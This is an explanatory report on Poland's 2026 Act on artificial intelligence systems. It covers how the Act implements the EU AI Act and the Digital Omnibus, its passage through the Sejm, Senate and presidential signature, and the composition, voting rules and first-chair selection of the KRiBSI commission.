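# Poland's 2026 law on artificial intelligence systems and the commission it creates

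## The EU rules behind the law, and what was left to Poland

On 24 July 2026 President Karol Nawrocki signed Poland's Act of 3 July 2026 on artificial intelligence systems (the AI Systems Act). It creates a regulator, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known as KRiBSI after its Polish name, to enforce the European Union's rules on AI in Poland. Most of those rules come from Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU AI Act, so a company that wants to know whether it may use a given AI system has to look there first. The Polish statute, published as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) in Dziennik Ustaw, the official journal of laws, sets out who checks compliance, by what procedure and with what consequences.

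### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Roughly like older EU laws on lifts, toys and medical devices, it places duties on whoever makes, sells or professionally uses an AI system, and these duties increase with the harm the system could do. The regulation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

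The two roles that matter most are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. When a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and each has its own duties. The regulation's term "operator" covers both, as well as importers, distributors and a few others.

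Some practices are illegal no matter who engages in them. The regulation bans systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, social scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment, the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and systems that infer employees' or pupils' emotions for anything other than medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 EU legislators extended the ban to AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

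High-risk systems are legal but must meet special requirements. A system counts as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the regulation's Annex III; National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. It also counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs a third party's assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a human can oversee it. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who relies on this exemption must write down the reasons and register the system, and a national authority can ask to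 see the assessment.

Transparency duties apply to many systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, for example with metadata or a digital watermark. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic but artificial images or recordings that could mislead. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

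A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties on systemic risk. The European Commission alone supervises the models, so the difference between a model and a system built on it matters in practice for Poland.

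### Why a directly applicable regulation still needs a national law

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state without a vote in any national parliament. Its ban on using AI to read employees' emotions, for example, applied in Poland on the same day as in France. But the Act leaves much of its enforcement to bodies that only the member states can set up.

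Each state must designate a single point of contact for the other states and the European Commission, and a market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market meet the rules and acts when they do not. Article 5 of the AI Systems Act gives KRiBSI both roles. Each state must also designate an authority to oversee the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems, and must provide for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing AI.

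Poland also had to set the procedures for enforcement. The regulation gives a market surveillance authority powers, but its inspectors need Polish rules on authorisation, deadlines, trade secrets and appeals. The AI Systems Act provides these rules, partly by amending other statutes. For example, it adds a new division to the Code of Civil Procedure so that a specialised court in Warsaw can hear appeals against KRiBSI.

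The regulation sets the maximum fines and requires member states to set the remaining rules on penalties. Under the current wording of its Article 99(1), national rules may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. They must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must take account of the economic situation of smaller companies. Poland mostly followed the EU scheme. Under Article 104 of the Act, KRiBSI imposes fines in the cases, in the amounts and under the conditions set out in the regulation's chapter on penalties. Elsewhere, the Polish parliament went further than the regulation requires, most visibly by creating the individual opinion, a written answer from KRiBSI on how the rules apply to one applicant's case. The opinion binds KRiBSI.

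Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities, according to the broadcaster TVN24's *Od dzisiaj można składać skargi na AI*. Poland missed that date by just over a year. The original list of prohibited practices, the most serious part of the EU AI Act, had applied since 2 February 2025, but no Polish authority could open a case or impose a fine under the regulation until 28 October 2026, almost 21 months later.

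### What the AI Systems Act covers and leaves out

Article 3 of the Polish Act applies it to the persons whom the EU AI Act covers, including foreign providers that sell into the Union. All fifteen definitions in Article 4 refer to definitions in the EU regulation, so any dispute about whether a piece of software is an "AI system" will depend on EU law.

The exclusions are more specific to Poland. Under Article 2 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, the Act does not apply to national defence, to national-security matters that involve the special services (the country's intelligence and security agencies), or to the tasks of the military intelligence and counter-intelligence services. Article 2(2) puts the Prime Minister, or the minister who coordinates the special services if there is one, in charge of controlling AI in those services, so the government checks its own agencies. The Act adds a little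 accountability, because the activity reports required by the law on the Internal Security Agency and the Foreign Intelligence Agency must now include a separate part on the use of AI. The police are not on the list of exclusions.

The law also excludes scientific research and development until researchers test a system in real-world conditions. A university team that trains a diagnostic model on archived scans does not have to deal with KRiBSI, but the exclusion no longer applies if the team tries the model out in a working hospital. Article 2 also excludes systems that went into use purely for research before the EU AI Act entered into force, and systems that the Act itself exempts. These exempt systems include software under free and open-source licences, unless it is high-risk or falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties.

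Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes do not take on a deployer's duties. This exemption covers only use with no connection to business activity, which under the Act includes farming and small-scale trade that Polish law does not require anyone to register. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot is therefore exempt. The Act does cover a farmer who uses an AI system to manage a herd, though most such systems will carry few duties or none.

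Article 3(2) also extends the Act's provisions on AI systems to general-purpose AI models, unless the Act provides otherwise. This extension seems to have little room to apply, because the European Commission supervises those models.

### When the Act took effect

The government published the Act on 27 July 2026, and under Article 127 it took effect in stages.

One provision began to apply on 28 July, the day after publication. It requires the minister responsible for digital affairs to prepare for KRiBSI's start, including by setting up a unit in the ministry to serve it. Most of the Act began to apply on 11 August, after the standard fourteen days. This part contained the general provisions, the article that creates KRiBSI, the rules on its membership and organisation, and the chapters on assessment bodies and the regulatory sandbox.

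The enforcement provisions took effect last. Article 127 postponed the articles on individual opinions and the chapters on inspections, proceedings, settlements and penalties until three months after publication. That period began on 27 July and ended on 27 October, so these provisions took effect on Wednesday 28 October 2026. The daily newspaper Rzeczpospolita gave this date in *Od dziś rusza nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, and TVN24 confirmed it on the day. The amendments to the Code of Civil Procedure took effect at the same time, so companies could challenge KRiBSI's fines in court from the day it gained the power to impose them.

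Between 11 August and 28 October, Article 6 already listed inspections and decisions among KRiBSI's tasks, but the chapters it needed to carry them out were not yet law. In September the technology site Spider's Web, in *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026), described a commission that existed on paper and had very little time to become able to take cases.

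### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU amended its AI Act while Poland was finishing its own law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026, five days after the Polish Act. The EU published it on 24 July, the day Nawrocki signed the Polish Act, and it entered into force on 27 July, the day the Polish Act appeared in Dziennik Ustaw. The overlap did little harm because the Polish Act ties its definitions and fines to articles of the EU AI Act, which applies directly anyway. The dates changed by the Omnibus therefore apply in Polish cases without any amendment to the Polish Act.

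The main change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. In the Polish version of the signed text, Parlament Europejski i Rada's *Akt zbiorczy prawa cyfrowego dotyczący AI* (2026), the legislators attribute the delay to technical standards arriving late and national authorities being set up late. They don't name the countries that were late, but Poland was plainly one of them. The dates below follow Articles 111 and 113 of the EU AI Act, as amended by the omnibus.

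| Date | What begins to apply | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibited practices | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on national authorities and most penalties | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties | High-risk requirements removed from this date |
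| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | New bans; four extra months for older generators |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III fields | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

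The omnibus also changed some of the duties themselves. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not become high-risk for that reason. The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, which will get equivalent requirements under its own EU regulation from 2 August 2028. The omnibus also softened the duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient level of knowledge about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge.

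### What KRiBSI can enforce now, and what it cannot yet

In early December 2026, KRiBSI can act on two main sets of EU rules, the prohibited practices and the transparency duties, except for certain systems of the largest technology companies that the European Commission supervises. Pamela Krzypkowska, now its chair, drew the first inspection topics from both. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she named systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs at a Senate hearing in September, when she was still a candidate. Later that week, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm*, the list grew to include the labelling of deepfakes.

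Emotion recognition at work has been illegal since February 2025, and the duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since August 2026, so KRiBSI could act on either as soon as its powers began on 28 October. The specific ban that covers "undressing" apps did not take effect until 2 December.

A provider breaks that ban by marketing a system meant to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatably be made to produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters on prompts and outputs. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the material, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful pictures does not break it. The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons.

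The radio station RMF24, in *Unia zaostrza przepisy o AI. Koniec z intymnymi deepfake'ami*, counted private individuals among those whom the new bans cover. That looks doubtful where KRiBSI is concerned, because the AI Systems Act does not apply to a natural person who uses an AI system purely for personal ends. A case against someone who makes an intimate deepfake at home would more naturally go to the police and the criminal courts. The omnibus expressly allows criminal law to apply alongside the bans.

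KRiBSI cannot yet enforce the largest part of the regulation, the requirements for high-risk systems. It can act today if an employer uses AI to read employees' moods from a camera, or uses a chatbot that answers job applicants without their being able to tell that it is a machine. But if the employer uses AI that ranks applicants badly, on poor data and with no human oversight, the duties this would breach do not begin until 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected applicant may well have a claim under labour or data protection law, but not under these requirements.

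Michał Jackowski, who leads international cooperation in the AI working group attached to the digital ministry, similarly told TVN24 that people will really be able to complain about AI in education, lending, insurance and hiring only after full implementation. For these fields, that date is 2 December 2027, because they fall under Annex III. The channel's editors wrongly gave it as 2028, which is the date for regulated products.

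The high-risk requirements will apply to a system already on the market before its deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council text, this exemption applies to the type and model of a system. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment program before 2 December 2027 can therefore keep selling unchanged copies after that date without meeting the new requirements. But systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

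## How the bill became law, from the first draft to the signature

Poland took just over 21 months to get from a first draft to a signed Act, and the bill spent most of that time inside the government, before it reached parliament. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems was introduced to Sejm (No. 2443)*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a public consultation on the draft on 16 October 2024, and the bill reached the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, on 9 April 2026. The EU's deadline for naming a market surveillance authority had passed eight months earlier. The two houses of parliament then passed the bill in about twelve weeks.

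### Drafting in the ministry

The ministry began with an open pre-consultation on who should supervise AI, held from 2 to 23 April 2024, before the EU AI Act entered into force. The *Uzasadnienie*, the government's explanatory statement to the bill, reports that a clear majority of respondents wanted a new authority. Respondents to a three-week call for comments are not a representative sample, so this result alone is weak evidence of wider support.

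The government gave several reasons for creating a new commission instead of giving the work to an existing office. It argued that the minister for digital affairs could not do the job because the EU AI Act requires the authority to be independent. The competition and consumer authority (UOKiK), the telecoms authority (UKE) and the data protection authority (UODO) had all recently taken on heavy new duties under EU law. The Act also requires staff who between them have a thorough knowledge of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, product risks and technical standards, and few people in Poland have this expertise. If several offices shared the work, each would need its own experts and they would compete to hire them. The government also noted that Spain had already chosen to create a specialised body.

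The staffing argument is good, but it supports having a single authority more than creating a new one. Poland could have given the whole task to an existing office, such as UODO or UKE. According to the statement, however, the existing offices were overloaded and none had the right legal status or staff.

The ministry revised the draft in February 2025 and again in September 2025. An early version exempted private individuals only from the duties in Articles 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act, which concern high-risk systems. A later version exempted them from deployers' duties in general, and the final Polish law kept this broader exemption. Without it, someone who made a deepfake at home for fun might have had to answer to KRiBSI for failing to label it.

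The Council of Ministers adopted the bill on a Tuesday, according to TVP Info, the public broadcaster's news service. This was no later than 7 April 2026, judging by the date the bill reached the Sejm.

The government presented the bill as only part of a system of supervision. According to the explanatory statement, other authorities will eventually share the supervision of high-risk systems in fields such as medicine, transport and border control. The ministry had first waited for the European Commission's guidelines on those systems, and then for the Digital Omnibus on AI. It planned further legislation to cover this shared supervision, so the AI Systems Act is unlikely to be Poland's last law on the subject.

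### Committee work in the Sejm

The bill became Sejm print 2443. On 23 April the employers' organisation Konfederacja Lewiatan sent the Speaker a set of proposed amendments, *Propozycje poprawek Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). The bill had its first reading on 29 April, as the trade magazine IT w Administracji reported, and the Sejm sent it to the committee on digital affairs the same day.

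Most of the rewriting happened quickly. A standing subcommittee on AI, chaired by Grzegorz Napieralski of the Civic Coalition, the largest governing party, reviewed the bill on 13 and 14 May. It produced a full new text, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie podkomisji* (2026). The full committee met on 13 and 28 May and reported on 2 June.

That report, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), also contains two minority motions that the committee had rejected. Piotr Uściński of Law and Justice, the largest opposition party, tabled them with two other MPs. One would have required a three-fifths majority in the Sejm to appoint KRiBSI's chair. The other would have filled the five-person panel that selects candidates for the two deputy chairs with one nominee each from the chair, the Social Council (KRiBSI's advisory body), the head of UODO, the president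 of the Polish Academy of Sciences and the Commissioner for Human Rights.

Both motions were about political control. Uściński's three-fifths rule would have required 264 votes with roughly 440 MPs present. The governing coalition could gather between 227 and 239 on contested questions, so it would have needed opposition votes to choose a chair.

### The vote of 11 June

MPs debated the bill on 10 June. The record of the Sejm (2026) lists the digital minister, Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski, as the government's speaker. MPs tabled 19 amendments, which the committee considered the same day. The committee recommended all six amendments from Lewica, the left-wing coalition party, and none of the thirteen from Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party unconnected with the employers' organisation, according to the Sejm's *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i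 Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026). The committee's chair, Bartłomiej Pejo, is a Konfederacja MP. Gawkowski belongs to Lewica, so its six amendments were probably the government's corrections.

The Sejm followed the committee's advice on every amendment. The table gives the most important results from the record of the Sejm (2026) for 11 June.

| Proposal | Tabled by | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
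| Three-fifths majority to appoint the chair | Uściński and two others | 204 | 227 | 1 |
| Human rights commissioner's nominee on the panel for deputies | Uściński and two others | 205 | 227 | 5 |
| One month for the Senate to decide on a new chair | Lewica | 239 | 199 | 2 |
| Two of the panel's five seats for the chair's nominees | Lewica | 410 | 1 | 26 |
| A role for the medicines and medical devices office | Lewica | 420 | 1 | 20 |
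| No extension of the Act to general-purpose AI models | Konfederacja | 76 | 233 | 128 |
| Inspectors' access limited to data strictly necessary for assessing risk | Konfederacja | 203 | 237 | 0 |
| Fines cut by 10% to 90% if the party complies within three months | Konfederacja | 198 | 237 | 0 |
| One month to challenge KRiBSI's procedural orders in court | Konfederacja | 203 | 233 | 5 |
| The whole bill | Government | 421 | 3 | 18 |

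The record gives vote totals but no breakdown by party. Eleven of Konfederacja's thirteen amendments received between 198 and 205 votes. Konfederacja is a small party, so most of these votes must have come from Law and Justice. In the final vote, only 21 of the 442 MPs who took part did not support the bill. Law and Justice has many times that number of seats, so most of its MPs therefore voted for the bill they had just failed to amend.

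The 18 abstentions are weak evidence of MPs' attitudes to AI, because similar numbers abstained that day on a change to the Criminal Code and on parts of a bill about a metropolitan union in Pomerania.

The opposition's objections are clearest in the amendments it lost, several of which would have protected companies under inspection. One would have limited inspectors' access to a company's cloud storage to data that the company itself could access and that was absolutely necessary to assess the risks of an AI system. It would also have required inspectors to protect personal data and trade secrets. Another would have rewarded a company that obeyed a warning only after KRiBSI had fined it, provided that nobody had died or suffered serious injury.

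Other amendments concerned KRiBSI's reach and accountability. Konfederacja wanted to remove the paragraph that extends the Act's provisions to general-purpose AI models or, failing that, to limit it to what the EU AI Act provides. The Sejm rejected the milder version by 231 votes to 202. The party also wanted KRiBSI to give the Social Council brief reasons whenever it rejected the council's opinion. This request seems modest, since KRiBSI would have had to write only a few paragraphs and would still have made its own decisions, but the Sejm rejected it by 230 votes to 205.

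Konfederacja and Lewica proposed amendments that differed by a few words but not in substance. Each would require a party to report within 21 days on how it had carried out a warning. MPs rejected Konfederacja's by 232 votes to 202, and about a minute later all 440 who voted backed Lewica's.

### The Senate's corrections

The upper house, the Senate, passed 25 amendments on 25 June (Senat, 2026). Most corrected drafting errors, some of them basic. For example, the Sejm had given the year of a 2005 statute as 2025 and had left out the words that introduce the changes to another law.

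One of the Senate's more important changes was to delete Article 35, which conflicted with a later article on the asset declarations of KRiBSI's chair and deputies. Article 35 required all three to file with the minister for digital affairs. The later article, which amended a 1997 law on the business activities of public officials, required the chair to file with the Prime Minister and the deputies to file with the chair. The deletion resolved the conflict and removed one small link between KRiBSI and the ministry from which it was supposed to be independent.

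The Senate also worried about how the first chair would be appointed. The Sejm's text gave the two houses a shared two months from the Act's entry into force to make the appointment. The Sejm could have used nearly all of that time, leaving senators no time to meet or deliberate before the deadline. The Senate called this a procedural trap. It proposed one month for the Sejm, then one month for itself, then one month for the chair to call KRiBSI's first meeting. If the Senate did not vote within its month, it would be deemed to have consented. It proposed the same rule for dismissing a chair, for which the Sejm had set no time limit.

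Other amendments settled which conflict-of-interest rules apply to KRiBSI's leaders. The Sejm's text had not made clear whether the Act's bans on outside work replaced those in the 1997 law or added to them. The Senate chose to apply only the Act's bans. If a chair broke them, the Sejm could remove the chair with the Senate's consent, after a motion from the Social Council.

The bill then returned to the Sejm, where a Senate amendment stands unless an absolute majority votes to reject it. The digital committee considered the amendments on 2 July. Its report on the Senate's resolution, *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), listed thirteen amendments that MPs could vote on together. The Sejm accepted some of the 25 amendments on 3 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and this vote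 completed the Act.

The deletion of Article 35 was kept, because later articles are numbered one lower in the published text. That text also includes a correction to the clause on the military intelligence services. Both changes belong to the group of thirteen, so the other eleven very probably passed with them.

### What changed between the government bill and the Act

The ministry names four improvements that parliament made: better terms for participants in the regulatory sandbox, fewer prohibitions and orders, more openness about the chair and deputies, and stronger protection of trade secrets. A comparison of the texts shows other changes that the ministry does not mention, including one that makes KRiBSI's advice harder to get.

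The government bill, the Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, let a company seeking individual opinions describe several situations in one application, at 150 złoty each, and apply as often as it liked. The subcommittee limited each application to a single issue and made applicants wait 30 days before submitting another. Both limits are in the text that went to the Senate, the Sejm's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), and in the published Act. The price per question is roughly the same, but a company can now submit only roughly twelve questions a year. A firm with five urgent questions about a new product needs about four months to submit them all.

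There is a reasonable case for the limits. Under a rule already in the government bill, if KRiBSI misses its deadline for an opinion, the applicant's own view of the law counts as the official answer. Without limits, a company could have swamped a small office with questions and collected favourable answers by default. The subcommittee also closed a smaller gap. The government bill refunded the fee whenever an applicant withdrew, but the Act refunds it only if the applicant withdraws before KRiBSI issues the opinion.

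Trade secrets gained some protection. Under the government bill, KRiBSI had to remove names and secrets from its opinions before publishing them, but it alone decided what was secret. The subcommittee added that KRiBSI may ask the company which information to remove, though the safeguard is weaker because the company has no right to be asked. Lewica's amendment on court proceedings is firmer. It allows the Competition Court, the Warsaw court that hears appeals against KRiBSI, to disclose one party's trade secrets to another only when conditions set by the law are met.

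Parliament also changed how KRiBSI's leaders are chosen. The Senate now has one month to decide on the Sejm's choice of chair, and if it does not decide in that time, it is deemed to have consented. The chair names two of the five members of the panel that selects candidates for deputy, including the member who presides. The Social Council, UODO and the Academy of Sciences name one each.

The government bill called KRiBSI's other four members "representatives" of UOKiK and of the financial, broadcasting and telecoms authorities. Under the Act, those authorities only nominate them. The new wording fits better with the rule that every member is independent, since a representative would normally be expected to follow instructions from the office that sent them.

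The text that went to the Senate let sandbox participants obtain individual opinions without paying, but another paragraph still required KRiBSI to demand proof of payment and to leave the application unanswered if none came. The Senate removed this contradiction in one of the thirteen amendments that very probably passed.

The Sejm made the last important addition on 11 June, when it adopted one of Lewica's amendments. The government bill amended nine other statutes, and this amendment added a tenth, the law on the office that registers medicines, medical devices and biocides. The change gave that office a part in designating the bodies that assess AI in medical devices.

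### The president's signature

Nawrocki signed the Act on 24 July, three weeks after parliament finished work on it, and it appeared in the journal of laws three days later as item 1003. He said he signed it because the supervision of AI needed order and because of the dangers of identity theft, deepfakes and harm to children. On deepfakes and abusive images of children, the Act adds a Polish authority to enforce the EU's rules. Identity theft is mainly a matter for the police and the criminal courts.

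The government had some reason to worry, because Nawrocki had vetoed a bill in January 2026 that would have implemented the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. The bill would have let officials order illegal content blocked. Nawrocki called this administrative censorship and compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Nawrocki had also vetoed a bill on crypto-assets in December 2025, partly because it would have let the authorities block companies' websites. Digital Watch's *Polish parliament upholds presidential veto on crypto bill* reports that the Sejm failed to reach the three-fifths majority needed to override him. The government then proposed a revised bill, which critics considered largely unchanged, and he vetoed it in February. According to the news site Coin Insider, the second attempt to override him fell 20 votes short.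 Like the AI Systems Act, the platform and crypto bills gave Polish authorities powers to enforce EU rules that already applied.

This bill probably fared better partly because Nawrocki's main objection to the platform bill applied less to it. He had objected to officials under the government's control deciding what people may publish. KRiBSI mainly supervises AI products and their use, and parliament chooses its chair, although the digital ministry provides its staff.

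The second is the level of support in the Sejm. The coalition could pass its crypto bills but could not override a veto without help from the opposition. The AI bill had won 421 of 442 votes on 11 June, far more than the three-fifths needed for an override. Law and Justice had backed Nawrocki for the presidency, and its MPs might have changed sides after a veto, but he would have had to reject a bill that most of them had just voted for.

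## Who sits on the commission and how its first chair was chosen

KRiBSI has seven seats and decides cases by a vote of its members. Officials in the digital ministry may carry out some of its other tasks in its name, but only the members can issue decisions and orders.

### The seven seats

Under Article 19 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, KRiBSI consists of a chair, two deputy chairs and four other members, one each named by UOKiK, UKE, the financial supervisor (KNF) and the broadcasting council (KRRiT). The chair and deputies are salaried employees. The other four can claim travel and accommodation costs but receive no pay, so they presumably keep their main jobs.

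UODO, Poland's data protection authority, has no seat on the commission, although many AI systems process personal data. The chair may invite it, other public bodies and outside experts to speak at a sitting. Representatives of government ministers may also attend without a vote, and the Act does not require them to be invited.

Industry bodies had criticised a similar arrangement in the February 2025 draft. KIGEiT, the chamber of electronics and telecommunications companies, objected in its *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025) that the members would mainly be inspection bodies, with nobody from science or business. A seat for business would be hard to defend, since its holder would vote on fines for competitors or clients. The case for a scientist is stronger, because none of the four authorities specialises in AI. The Act gives outsiders only an advisory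 role, mainly through the Social Council.

Another chamber of technology companies, PIIT (2025), doubted that members sent by other offices would act independently of those offices or do the work needed to keep up with AI. It predicted that these members would at best advise the chair and deputies, and that it would become unclear who was responsible for decisions. It suggested a professional body of KRiBSI's own employees, for which the other authorities could still propose candidates.

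Under the Act every member is independent, but little in it protects the independence of the four nominees. The articles on membership set no term of office or qualifications for them, and they don't limit when an authority may replace the person it named. An official who votes against the wishes of their own office may also have to keep working there.

### How parliament appoints and dismisses the chair

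The chair has much firmer protection. Under the first draft, from 2024, the Prime Minister would have picked the chair from candidates selected by a qualifying committee. The Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG), in its *opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), wanted a guarantee that the committee's members would know enough about AI to judge the candidates. The final Act drops the committee and has parliament choose the chair. The chair therefore owes less to the government, but no expert panel compares the candidates.

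Under Article 28, the Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent. If the Senate doesn't respond within one month of receiving the Sejm's resolution, it is taken to have consented. The Act gives the Sejm no way to override a refusal. Nobody may serve more than two terms. A chair whose term has expired stays in office until parliament appoints a successor, which prevents a gap but could keep someone in the post for months if the two houses disagree.

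A candidate must be a Polish citizen with a master's degree or its equivalent, a good reputation and no conviction for an intentional crime. A court ban on holding senior public posts also rules a candidate out. The chair must also have outstanding knowledge of AI, significant achievements in the field and at least three years in management at organisations working in information technology.

KIG had asked for criteria that would admit people from the humanities. The Act accepts a degree in any subject, so lawyers and philosophers can qualify, but the management requirement probably excludes those who have spent their whole careers in a university department.

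The same rule on the Senate's consent applies when the Sejm dismisses a chair early. Article 30 lists the permitted grounds:

- a final conviction for an intentional crime, including an intentional tax crime
- a court ban on holding senior public posts
- a breach of the Act's conflict-of-interest rules
- resignation
- loss of Polish citizenship
- inability to do the job because of an illness lasting more than three months

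The list includes neither poor performance nor a loss of political confidence. A new majority in the Sejm therefore cannot remove a chair because it dislikes KRiBSI's decisions. Parliament must also keep a chair who is merely bad at the job until the term ends. This is probably the right trade-off for a regulator that may have to fine public bodies.

This protection is weaker if the chair dies or the Sejm dismisses them. Under Article 29, the minister for digital affairs then chooses which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor. The Act's general rules on appointment give the Sejm no deadline for filling the vacancy, so the minister's chosen deputy could run KRiBSI for a long time.

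### The competition for the two deputies

The chair appoints the deputies for five years and must choose them from the winners of an open competition. Deputies need the same qualifications as the chair. The chair announces the competition at the ministry and in KRiBSI's section of the Public Information Bulletin, the official online register, and candidates have at least 21 days to apply.

The five-member panel then assesses the candidates' professional experience, knowledge and management skills. The chair names two of the panel's members, and all five must have knowledge and experience of AI or law. The panel may hand the assessment to an outside expert. It selects up to three people, ranks them in its minutes and explains its choice. The chair may appoint any of the people selected, whatever their rank.

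The competition gives outsiders three of the five votes on who reaches the final list, but it does less to make deputies independent once they are in office. The closed list of grounds for dismissal covers only the chair. Article 34 makes deputies employees "by appointment", whom the appointing body can normally dismiss at any time under the Labour Code. A deputy could argue that a fixed five-year term rules this out, but the Act does not settle the point. A deputy who often votes against the chair may therefore risk dismissal.

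### Conflicts of interest

The strictest bans apply to the chair and deputies. Under Article 35, they may not belong to a political party or trade union, or take another job, except teaching or research at a university or similar institution. They must also avoid public activity incompatible with the dignity of the office and anything that could create a conflict of interest. On taking office, each signs a statement declaring that they have no such conflict. None of these rules apply to the four nominees, so the Act does not stop a party member from holding one of their seats.

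Article 36 covers all seven members, the ministry staff who serve KRiBSI and outside contractors who work with them. They may not own shares in organisations supervised by KRiBSI and the minister for digital affairs, sit on their boards or take up work for them. They must also avoid other activities that could raise a suspicion of bias.

The ban on shares could be very wide, depending on whether it covers every organisation that KRiBSI supervises or only those that both KRiBSI and the minister supervise. KRiBSI supervises deployers as well as providers, and most large companies now use AI, so under the first reading a member could hardly own shares in any bank or retailer. That reading would also cause trouble for the four nominees, because the authorities that employ them may well use AI too. The second reading would cover far fewer organisations.

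Article 24 covers sittings on matters in which a member is a party. It applies a provision of the Code of Administrative Procedure under which officials step aside if there are plausible doubts about their impartiality. KRiBSI as a whole decides whether to exclude the chair or a deputy, and the chair decides whether to exclude other members.

These rules mainly cover members' current interests. As worded, Article 24 would not apply to a case about a system that a member helped build in an earlier job, unless that member was also a party to the case. But the general rules of administrative procedure may cover such a case.

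### Which members can carry a vote

KRiBSI votes openly, and at least five members must take part. Decisions need a simple majority, meaning more votes for than against. If the vote is tied, the chair, or a deputy the chair designates, has the casting vote.

The table applies when everyone present votes for or against. "Leaders" means the chair and the two deputies, and "nominees" means the four members named by other authorities.

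| Who votes | Votes needed | Groups that can carry a decision |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | The three leaders and one nominee; the chair, one deputy and two nominees; the four nominees alone |
| Three leaders and three nominees | 4, or 3 including the chair | The three leaders alone; the chair and any two others; the three nominees and one deputy |
| Three leaders and two nominees | 3 | The three leaders alone; the two nominees and any one leader |
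| The chair, one deputy and three nominees | 3 | The three nominees alone; the chair, the deputy and one nominee |
| The chair and four nominees | 3 | Any three nominees; the chair and two nominees |

The chair's casting vote can matter only when an even number of members vote for or against, for example because one of the seven is absent or abstains. When all seven vote for or against, a tie is impossible, and the four nominees can outvote the chair and both deputies.

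If one nominee misses a sitting, the three leaders can pass a decision with the chair's casting vote. If two are missing, the leaders have a majority without it. They still cannot act alone, because the quorum of five requires at least two nominees to take part.

The nominees could become mere advisers, as PIIT predicted, only if they stay away or habitually follow the chair. The Act makes taking part fairly easy, since KRiBSI can meet by video link or vote on documents circulated in writing.

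### How parliament chose the first chair

The Act left parliament to work out how to find candidates. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm changed its rules of procedure so that its Speaker or any 35 MPs could nominate a candidate, according to Łozińska's article *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* (2026) in the daily Dziennik Gazeta Prawna.

Civil society groups worried that the first chair would be chosen out of public view. On 10 September the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska published *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), an appeal to the Speakers of both houses made with 21 other organisations. The groups wanted parliament to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing where the candidates would present their experience and plans and answer questions from civil society. They argued that the first chair would strongly influence how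 Poland applied the new rules.

Parliament met both demands, at least formally. A day after the appeal appeared, Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that a hearing would take place on 15 September and that nominations were open until 14 September. The only candidate at that point was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department at the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and nobody else came forward.

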